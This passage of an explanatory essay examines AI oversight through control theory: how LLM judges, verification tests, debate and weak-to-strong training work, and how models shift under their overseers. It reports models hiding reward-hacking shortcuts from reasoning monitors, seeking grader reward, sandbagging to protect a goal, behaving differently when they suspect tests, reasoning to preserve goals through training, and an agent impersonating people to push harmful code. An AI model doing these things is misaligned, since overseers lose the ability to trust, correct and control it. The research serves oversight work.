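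The eigenvalue condition for pinning can't predict these thresholds because it applies to fixed links, and these agents met at random. The old convention is also usually stable, so agents return to it after a few failed games, whereas a chaotic node doesn't settle anywhere by itself. The committed agents have to appear often enough in the other agents' short records to outweigh the old name. If 5 of 24 agents are committed, about one of an ordinary agent's last five partners will have been committed, and that was enough for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

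Once a group has switched, the committed agents may no longer be necessary. Groups running on three of the four models kept to either name indefinitely when left alone. Groups running on the fourth, Llama 3.1, abandoned the weak name without outside pressure. If ten committed agents imposed that name, they would presumably have to stay to maintain it.

The experiment used arbitrary letters, so it provides little evidence about how easily a minority could overturn a convention that agents have reasons to keep, such as a safety rule. It also did not test agents with fixed contacts, where the position of the committed agents might matter as much as their number.

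It does show that tests on single agents can miss what a group will do. With no history, a single Llama 3.1 agent chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet when groups of these agents played the game, all 40 groups settled on M. The preference appeared only after agents had played a few games with one another, so an overseer who tested them one at a time would have missed it.

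## Check what the overseer can see and verify

Most of the small controllers in physics measured far more than they acted on. One pushed only two sites on a ring of 20 logistic maps but measured all 20. An overseer of an AI system often sees only the finished answer. It can judge answers reliably only if good and bad ones look different in what it sees, and if it can do the work needed to tell them apart.

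### What an AI judge needs to see

Companies increasingly use one language model, the judge, to check what another has written. Nitish Kumar and two colleagues at the company Hosho studied such judges in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, treating each as a regulator in Ashby's sense. On seven public datasets, they kept the judge and its task the same and varied only the material they gave it.

In one case, someone asked an AI system what it typically costs to add a storey to a home. The system found three relevant passages and answered that they didn't settle the question. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also had the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The answer was cautious and well written, and nothing in its wording could have revealed the mistake.

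A more capable judge didn't make up for the missing passages. Kumar and colleagues scored three judges by F1, which combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its complaints that are correct. A perfect judge scores 1. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of the three, scored 0.217 without the source document, while a mid-tier judge scored 0.336 with it. On a second dataset, where guessing would score 0.5, all three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Three judges are too few to show that no model could do better without the source, since a model that already knew building costs might have caught the error.

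When the judge received only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. But it made slightly more false complaints (3.73 per correct answer instead of 3.36), enough to miss the standard the researchers had set in advance. As with pinning a network, the choice of sentences mattered more than their number. When the judge received the rest of the source without those sentences, its false complaints nearly tripled. A person or program still has to search the whole source to find the closest sentences.

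Extra material can also make a judge worse. For news summaries, the judge wrongly objected to 31% of correct sentences when it had the original article. Adding a correct human-written summary raised that to 70%. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated the human summary as the standard and objected to anything missing from it. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

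People can have the right information and still fail to use it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system misled them, even though the information they needed was in front of them. It also argues that overseers lose the skill to check work once an AI does all of it, and recommends regular practice without the AI.

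### Acting on a faulty measurement

Kumar and colleagues then closed the loop by having models revise their answers in response to the judge's reports. A program scored the revisions, so a judge's mistakes could not hide themselves in the results. The table shows the percentage of requirements met or answers correct after one revision:

| Feedback | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic |
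|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Judge without the task or source | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Judge with the task or source | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| Only a request to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Exact report from the scoring program | 90 | 81 | 91 |

On the instruction-following task, models that were only asked to revise fixed 98 requirements and broke 56. With reports from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, they fixed 90 and broke 331. In a separate three-round run, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68%. The judge kept reporting faults that didn't exist, so its feedback became the main disturbance.

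A judge in a real product would usually see the user's request, though perhaps not the company's private instructions. In a follow-up test, the judge saw the request without its requirements on format, length and wording. The share of requirements met fell by 8 percentage points, to 14 points below the share met after simply asking for a revision.

The arithmetic results suggest that "just revise" isn't a safe default. A model can reread its instructions and find something it missed, but a finished calculation gives it nothing new to consult, so pressure to revise often led the models to change correct answers. The benefit of good material also depended on the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and had the material, results improved on all three tasks by 6 to 16 points.

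Longer reports did not reliably help more than shorter ones. A bare score from 1 to 5, which carries at most 2.3 bits, raised the share of requirements met by 3.6 points. A list of the requirements that the judge marked as failed raised the share by only 1.3 points, while an accurate list from the scoring program raised it by 7.4. These results fit the Touchette-Lloyd bound, since a long report full of mistakes can carry little information.

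Ashby's theory was less useful for predicting the size of these effects. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before running the experiments and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met their success criteria, although 50 went in the expected direction. The researchers kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when they wrote them.

### Checking a product without repeating the work

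An overseer that has the right material may still lack the time or ability to redo the work, but in some cases it can check the result without redoing it. For example, a test that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s checks the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) with a small fraction of the computation needed to multiply them.

Suppose a producer multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B, and reports the product C. The ordinary method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of the million entries in C, or a billion in all. To check C, the verifier makes a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes a million multiplications, and the verifier does this three times, so one trial takes about three million.

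A two-row example shows how the test catches an error. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the producer reports 51 instead of 50:

| Random list r | A × (B × r) | Reported C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
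| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

Each trial catches a wrong product at least half the time. If an entry of C is wrong, changing the position in r that multiplies it from 0 to 1, with all other positions fixed, changes the discrepancy in that row, so at most one of the two values can make the discrepancy zero. After 20 independent trials, a wrong product has less than a one in a million chance of passing, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The 20 trials take 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the original billion.

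Ordinary spot checks are much weaker. With the same three million multiplications, the verifier could recompute 3,000 of C's million entries. If only one entry were wrong, the spot check would have a 0.3% chance of finding it, whereas a single Freivalds trial has at least a 50% chance because its calculation uses every entry of C.

The check is equally reliable whatever the producer's intentions or intelligence, provided the producer commits to C before it learns r. If it knew that r would be (1, 1), it could report a second row of (42, 51), which is wrong but has the right sum of 93. The verifier must also have A and B, because with C alone it would be in the same position as Kumar's judge without the passages.

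### Interactive proofs

Many claims don't have such a short test, but a verifier can sometimes check them by questioning the producer. In an interactive proof, the producer is called the prover, and it may have unlimited computing power and may try to deceive the verifier.

Suppose that a formula has 30 inputs, each 0 or 1, and the prover claims to know the sum of the formula's values over all 2³⁰ combinations, which is more than a billion. The verifier can check the sum in 30 rounds:

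1. The prover sends a short polynomial that shows how the sum depends on the first input, with the other 29 already summed over. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
2. The verifier picks a random number from a trillion possibilities and puts it into the polynomial in place of the first input. The result becomes a new claim about the other 29 inputs.
3. The prover and verifier repeat this for each remaining input. Every input then has a number, and the verifier evaluates the formula once to test the final claim.

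If the original total is false, the correct polynomial would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a false one. If each input appears with a power of at most 3, the false polynomial agrees with the correct one at no more than three points. The random number will almost certainly miss those points, which leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. This continues until the verifier's own calculation exposes the false claim. The prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 30 × 3 in a trillion.

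Carsten Lund and colleagues devised this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to any question that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, even if doing so took astronomically long. One such question is whether White can force a win in a chess-like game with a limited number of moves. The verifier's work stays small, but the prover may have to do an enormous amount.

The hard part for an overseer is meeting the proof's conditions. Someone has to express the claim as an exact formula that the verifier can evaluate correctly once, and a claim like "this summary is fair" has no such formula.

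### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method that might work for questions in ordinary language. Two AI models defend opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, and training rewards the one the judge prefers. For example, to decide whether White can force a win in a game such as chess, one model would play White and the other Black, and the judge would only have to recognize who won. If both play perfectly, the result gives the right answer, even though the judge sees only one of the many possible games.

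The proposal included an experiment with handwritten digits. A judge that saw six pixels of an image named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debating programs chose them. As with the 11% of a source, a small view was enough when something that could see more chose it well.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with language models in 2024. The debaters had read a story, while the judge could see only their arguments and the quotations a program had confirmed were in the text. Debate raised the accuracy of language-model judges from 48% to 76%, and of human judges from 60% to 88%. In a broader study the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped when the judge lacked a text that the debaters had read. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had mixed results compared with letting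 the judge answer alone.

Debate assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument and show it to the judge. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described arguments for which this fails. Suppose a dishonest debater gives a 1,000-step argument with one false step, and the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is false. A judge with time to examine only one step has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the error. In a 2025 proposal by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater assigns probabilities to the other's claims, and so doesn't have to locate a single false step. Their guarantee holds only if the answer doesn't depend on very small changes in those probabilities.

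Debate also requires the two models to compete. If they cooperate against the judge, or if one is much better at arguing, the winner may be wrong.

### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

Another approach doesn't require the overseer to verify each answer. Instead, the overseer gives a model imperfect labels and relies on it to learn the task better than the overseer can do it. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by having a small model stand in for people. They trained a strong model on the small model's answers and measured

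gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 80%, and a strong model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered two thirds of the gap between the supervisor and the strong model. With GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level model as the supervisor, the best method recovered close to 80% of the gap on standard language tasks. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to what overseers do.

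Moses Charikar and colleagues explained part of this effect in 2024. For a class of idealized students that are able to represent the truth, they proved that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

where each term is an average squared difference. Suppose that the true value is always 10 and a supervisor gives the labels 8, 12, 9 and 11. A student that can only learn a constant will learn 10, the average, and make no error. If the labels are all 12, the student will learn 12. A student can average out scattered mistakes, but it copies a consistent one, which is the kind an overseer is likely to make if it misunderstands the subject or if a model has misled it.

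Later work reduced the supervisor's role. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had a model label examples itself by searching for labels that were consistent with each other and easy for it to predict. On tests that included judging mathematical solutions, this worked as well as training on correct labels. The method couldn't discover an arbitrary preference, such as a liking for poems that mention the sun. In 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that AI agents searching for new training methods recovered 97% of the gap between two small models, compared with 23% for two people working for a week. The agents could test many ideas because a program scored each one against known answers. Overseers of stronger models won't have those answers. The agents' best method also made no clear difference on a production model.

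### How success changes with the gap in ability

In a 2025 paper on scaling laws for oversight, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied what happens as the gap in ability grows between an overseer and a more capable opponent. The two play a game in which the opponent tries to fool the overseer. Ability is rated on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win 10 games out of 11.

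They also considered chains in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. With a total gap of 400 points, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding a hidden enemy in a group) | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw planted in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

Whether a chain helps depends on how much easier the overseer's task is than the opponent's. If the task gives the overseer a 600-point head start, the overseer beats an opponent 400 points stronger 76% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points raises this to 83%, since each step succeeds 91% of the time and both must succeed. Four steps of 100 points bring it down to 80%, because every extra step is another chance to fail. Without a head start, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%.

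These games used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The dependence on the task is more likely to hold for newer models. Freivalds's test is an extreme case, in which no increase in the producer's ability overcomes the verifier's advantage.

### Mathematics that a program can check

Mathematical proof now gives overseers a similar advantage. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. A mathematician has to write out the proof in far more detail than a journal would print, which used to take years for a major theorem.

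Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of AI agents formalized the theorem's proof in 11 days in 2026. They wrote 13 million lines, which would take 150 days to read at one line per second without a break. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally gave high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after Peng's team moved them to a platform that kept a map of which statements still needed proof.

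Nobody had to read the 13 million lines to trust the result, because Lean checked the steps and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second program confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. This matters because Lean doesn't check whether a statement means what people think it means. If someone accidentally defined the numbers in question in a way that no number could satisfy, the theorem would be true but worthless.

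In October 2026, the company Axiom Math completed a larger proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original runs to about 15,000 pages by around 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published proofs, one of which required a different route to a major theorem. The small checking program had therefore caught mistakes still in the literature after decades of expert attention.

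Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that an even larger team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. The agents had a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier project, so people and earlier agents had already settled much of what to prove.

Lean made the agents' proof easy to verify, but a correct proof doesn't show what else the agents did while writing it. Anthropic therefore ran each agent in an isolated environment without internet access, and a separate program checked every command and file edit before it took effect. Another monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

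### Research that nobody can check yet

Safety research has few results that a program can check in this way. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs for which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

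The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of about 10 points either way, so 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs that answered different research questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

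People found the task difficult too. Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion, and discussion and the filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%. A reader objected in the online comments on *TASTE* that the models had no chance to discuss their choices. One of the researchers replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of people who have discussed the proposals.

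The test also measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal would have worked, because nobody carried out the projects. One *TASTE* researcher expects models to get much better at judging research whose results can be scored, because developers can train and select models on those scores. For proposals about risks from systems that don't exist yet, developers have only the experts' opinions, and a model that learned to match them would also learn the experts' shared mistakes.

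## Check whether the system changes in response to its controller

The same rule governed William Ditto's metal ribbon on the last day of the experiment as on the first, whatever the controller had done in between. Chaos control depends on this, and on the system returning near the target by itself, suffering no lasting damage while the controller waits or fails, and not anticipating the controller. AI models meet some of these conditions better than the ribbon did and others much worse.

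A model's weights are usually fixed while people are using it, so the same text gives the same probabilities for the next token. An overseer's earlier corrections affect the model only as part of that text. When developers train the model on an overseer's verdicts, the weights change, and a controller designed for the old weights may not suit the new ones.

### When the rule depends on the policy

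In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that equations fitted to past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. People act on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes their behaviour and therefore the equations that describe it.

Inflation and unemployment provided one of his examples. With invented numbers, suppose that

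unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

where all three are percentages. If people expected 2% inflation throughout the period on record, the data fit a simpler equation exactly: unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. A government that wants 4% unemployment therefore raises inflation to 4%. This works at first. Once people expect 4%, unemployment returns to 5%, and inflation is twice what they used to expect.

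The full equation held throughout, but the simpler one failed because it left out a variable that had stayed constant in the data. Similarly, someone who could follow every weight during training, and knew what each one did, would still have a fixed rule to work with. Overseers mostly see behaviour, so the rule they have to work with changes.

A feedback controller can fail for the same reason. Suppose that a deviation grows by half at each step, and that the controller subtracts k times the deviation:

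next deviation = (1.5 − k) × deviation

Setting k to 1.5 removes the deviation in one step. But if the system learns to offset 80% of any push it expects, the multiplier becomes 1.5 − 0.2k. At k = 1.5 this is 1.2, so the deviation keeps growing, and k must exceed 2.5 to stop the growth. If the system offset the whole push, no value of k would work. A single test push before control began would not reveal this problem, because the system wouldn't be expecting the push.

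If a correction loses its effect with repeated use, the system may be changing in response to its controller. To notice this, an overseer needs a measurement that isn't used in training, because the one used in training may keep improving even as the correction weakens.

### A penalty that moves a behaviour out of sight

Suppose that a model can do a task honestly or take a shortcut that fools the grader, the program that scores its work. When it takes a shortcut, it may or may not mention this in its written reasoning. Honest work succeeds 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6 on average, while a shortcut always earns 1. An overseer reads the reasoning and deducts 0.6 for any shortcut mentioned there. Each round of training multiplies the share of each behaviour by its score, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%:

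| Round | Honest work | Shortcut, mentioned | Shortcut, silent | All shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 85.5% | 8.6% | 5.9% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 80.8% | 3.6% | 15.6% | 19.2% |
| 6 | 64.3% | 1.3% | 34.4% | 35.7% |
| 8 | 40.0% | 0.4% | 59.6% | 60.0% |

The overseer sees steady improvement. For the first two rounds the improvement is real, because the penalty removes mentioned shortcuts faster than unmentioned ones spread. After that, shortcuts increase overall, even though the mentioned ones keep declining.

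With the penalty, shortcuts make up 60% of the model's work by round 8, compared with 94% without it. But the overseer sees fewer than one in a hundred of them, compared with nine in ten without the penalty. A better grader would help more than the penalty does. If shortcuts succeeded only half the time, whether or not the model mentioned them, they would fall to 5.5% of its work by round 8 without any penalty.

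Nobody in this example rewards silence. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such side effects with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the equation gives

change in the trait's share = share × (growth factor − 1)

where the growth factor is how much training multiplies the probability of answers with the trait, on average. In the first round the average score is 0.572, so silent shortcuts grow by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.572 = 1.75, and their share rises from 2% to 3.5%. A trait spreads whenever the answers that have it score above average, whatever the reason for their scores.

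Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. They rewarded only correct answers, but most versions of the training questions included a hint from another person. They varied how often the hint was right, with three runs for each setting. When hints were right at most a quarter of the time, the models ended up ignoring wrong hints. When hints were right half the time, one model in three came to follow almost every wrong hint, and when they were right 75% or 90% of the time, two in three did.

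A model trained without hints answered 99% of the questions correctly, so the arithmetic wasn't too hard. Following the hint was presumably an easier way to earn reward early on. An overseer who looked only at questions with correct hints would have seen nothing wrong.

### What happened in a training run at Google

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that resembles the example with the shortcuts. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent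 Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted the terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. Under that policy, the reasoning stays useful as a measurement because it isn't used as a control input.

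### Models that respond to their grader

A model that does what its developers want may be following their wishes or pursuing whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour is the same either way until the two conflict. Lucas warned about this kind of situation when he argued that data collected under one policy can't show what will happen under another.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to measure the difference. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while the company's leaders prefer honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The documents never described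 how an AI model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed about the grader, even though, according to the documents, the company's leaders wanted the opposite.

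The researchers also used coding choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose on average during training, while its choices between users, company leaders and EU law changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please one authority, and on short coding tasks it identified that authority every time.

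These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. Overseers therefore have to measure how far each model's behaviour depends on its grader.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to measure how often it takes actions aimed at its grader. In tests designed to reveal this tendency, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of cases but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so they took some of those actions without mentioning the grader.

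### Models that anticipate tests and training

Unlike a ribbon, an AI model sometimes behaves differently because someone is about to measure it. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and Apollo Research has published examples of models reasoning about hidden tests and about monitors that might catch them breaking a rule. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed to keep its developers from removing an ability it needed for a long-term goal.

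This can improve a model's test results without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 80% of tests, the measured rate of misbehavior is 2%. A newer model that recognizes 95% of tests would score 0.5%, although it is just as likely to misbehave in real use.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, faced this ambiguity in October 2026. It replayed a scenario in which an earlier model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they more often said they were in a test. The lower rate could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests or both. Evaluators can look for an effect of test recognition by comparing cases in which the model mentions a test with cases in which it doesn't, though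 a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

Models can also anticipate training. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape later models. It appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. The same reasoning could preserve a goal developers were trying to remove. In the feedback equation, the model would then be offsetting a push it expected.

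### Whether the system comes back

A chaotic system eventually returns near any of its orbits, so an OGY controller only has to wait until the system nears the target orbit. Physicists cannot return a fluid to exactly the state it was in before. AI developers have it easier in this respect, because they can restart a conversation from exactly the same state as often as they like and restore a saved copy of a model's weights.

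Training does not tend to return by itself, however. If training continued in the example with the shortcuts, honest work would fall to about one answer in 113,000 by round 30. If the overseer repaired the grader at that point, training would have almost no honest work to reward. Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. In simulations where Soubki and colleagues could calculate every probability exactly, a trait could not rise or fall if no possible answer had it.

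Developers can watch for this by counting how many answers they have to sample before a wanted behaviour appears. If the number keeps rising, they can restore earlier weights or train the model on written examples of the behaviour. Restoring them is less useful once other people have copies of the weights, and it doesn't undo anything the model has already done.

### What waiting costs when errors are permanent

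When the ribbon in Ditto's experiment escaped, it swayed chaotically until the controller stabilized it again, but this did no lasting harm. The heart tissue in Garfinkel's experiment eventually stopped beating for good, so the time before control took hold mattered. Waiting is risky if the uncontrolled system can do permanent harm.

Suppose that the average wait is T steps and that each uncontrolled step carries a small chance q of permanent harm. Waits in chaos control follow an exponential distribution, so

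chance that harm comes first = qT ÷ (1 + qT)

If the average wait is 1,000 steps and the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of harm during the wait is 9%. Making the nudges ten times smaller on the Hénon map lengthens the wait about 15 times, which raises the chance of harm to 60%. Small corrections are attractive when failure does little harm. Otherwise, a strong control that works from any state, such as a stop button, can be safer.

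AI developers can stop a system while they wait, which they couldn't do with a storm. If they keep a model out of use until it passes their tests, waiting takes time and costs money but does no other harm, provided that the tests are sealed off from the world or nothing in them is dangerous.

Anthropic found four incidents during cybersecurity tests in 2026 in which the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. A model that believes it is in a test can do real damage in these conditions, so the ability to recognize tests isn't a safeguard, even if the model would behave well in a situation it believed was real.

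In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 tests of seven models with internet access deliberately enabled. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were off, so the results don't apply to the models as people normally use them. The agent that went furthest submitted harmful code to an open-source project and posed as other people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

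The maintainer could stop the attack because the code needed approval before it took effect. This suggests putting a small controller just before any step that nobody can undo. When agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, a program similarly checked each of their commands before it ran. Such a check still has to recognize harmful actions, and it covers only the actions that pass through it.

Permanent harm is also hard to measure in advance. Even if the 122 runs were all alike and none did harm, the rate of harm could still be as high as 2.4% per run, at 95% confidence. Unsanctioned actions that caused no harm are more informative, because they are common enough to count and show which barriers had to hold to prevent it.

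### Using training to improve the rule

Training changes the rule, which can help an overseer. Training can give a model new behaviour, whereas OGY control can hold a system only on orbits it already has.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried to do this for good conduct in general. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), they trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The models improved on several alignment tests they weren't trained on. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with 100 rounds of training on 512 answers each. It also became harder to make the model misbehave by asking it to play a bad character. The effect was much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien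 attribute this to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

Højmark and colleagues urge caution about results like these because training might change a model's goals, or it might only teach the model what graders reward in more kinds of situations. Either would raise its scores on alignment tests. Giving the trained models conflicting beliefs about graders and developers, as in the o3 experiment, would help distinguish the two.

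A system that responds to its controller can also make control easier. If the system in the feedback equation reinforced half of each push instead of offsetting half, the multiplier would be 1.5 − 1.5k, and a k of 1 would be enough instead of 1.5. A model that understood why its overseer objected to one answer might correct many similar answers that the overseer never saw. This would be a form of buffering, but an overseer who relies on it has to know that the model is cooperating and has understood the objection. GLM-5.3 may have been trying to cooperate when it protected the goals it attributed to its developers.

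Lucas still thought economists could hope to predict how people respond to a policy if the policy followed a stable rule that people understood and the economists modelled how people form their expectations. The counterpart for AI would be a theory of how training changes a model. The Price equation isn't yet such a theory, because it needs the model's probabilities from both before and after each training step. In the hint experiment, it accounted for the final change to within 0.016 on average, on a scale where 1 means always switching answers with the hint, but Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them.

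Teun van der Weij and colleagues are working towards prediction with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model, in which varied enough training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

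A wider range of training tasks gives a trick that works on only one kind of task fewer chances to earn reward. If 1,000 rounds of training are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, such a trick gets at most 10 chances, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards gets 1,000. With only two kinds of task, the trick would get up to 500. Developers can't simply train on fewer kinds of task, because variety also teaches models skills that carry over to new work. If the prediction holds for large models, overseers should test for reward-seeking each time developers widen the range of training tasks, and before relying on earlier measurements of how the model responds to correction.
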